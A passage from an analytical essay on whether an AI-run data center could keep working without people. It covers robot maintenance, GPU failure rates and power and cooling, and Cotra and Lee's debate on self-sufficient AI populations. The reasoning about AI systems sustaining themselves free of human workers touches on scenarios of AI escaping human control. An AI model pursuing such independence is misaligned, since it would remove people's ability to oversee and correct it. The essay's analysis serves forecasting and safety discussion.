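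Robots would therefore stop working well before most of the servers, but their failure would have little effect until something else broke. If power and cooling lasted, a data center that lost all its robots in the first month could still have about 90% of its GPUs working a year later at Meta's failure rate. The robots matter much sooner if they also have to maintain the power and cooling, because one failed turbine or cooling pump can stop every server at once.

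### Running for a month and running indefinitely

How much robot maintenance a site needs depends on how long it has to run without people:

| Time without people | Robot maintenance needed |
|---|---|
| A month | Charging, restarts and perhaps a few spare robots |
| A year | Module exchange and recalibration, with parts from a storeroom |
| Ten years | Repair inside modules, and new batteries and seals |
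| Indefinitely | Making every part, including the chips |

Each entry assumes that power and cooling also last that long. For a month, that is much harder to ensure than anything the robots themselves need. The owner could keep extra robots and leave broken ones where they stopped, so it is reasonable not to count robot repair as a separate stage. Over a year, relying on spare robots becomes expensive, and module exchange becomes a normal part of running the site. Over longer periods, everything else depends on robot maintenance, as people who put it first argue.

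In the January essay that defined self-sufficient AI, Cotra makes a similar distinction between staying powered and growing. To grow, AI systems would also have to mine quartz, make chips and build power stations. But even a population that never grew would need new chips to replace those in failed servers and robot controllers once its stored spares ran out.

This explains how Lee can regard weekly breakdowns as tolerable for a small fleet, which can be repaired with stored parts for years, but ruinous for a large one. It doesn't resolve all of Cotra and Lee's dispute, since both were talking about AI that could sustain itself indefinitely. They would still disagree about how fast robots will improve and how many bodies an AI economy needs.

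Cotra expects a period when nobody can be sure whether a self-sufficient AI population exists, because it will be unclear whether the few people still working are replaceable. Large stocks of spare parts would make that harder to judge, since the robots would seem to need no people until the parts ran out.
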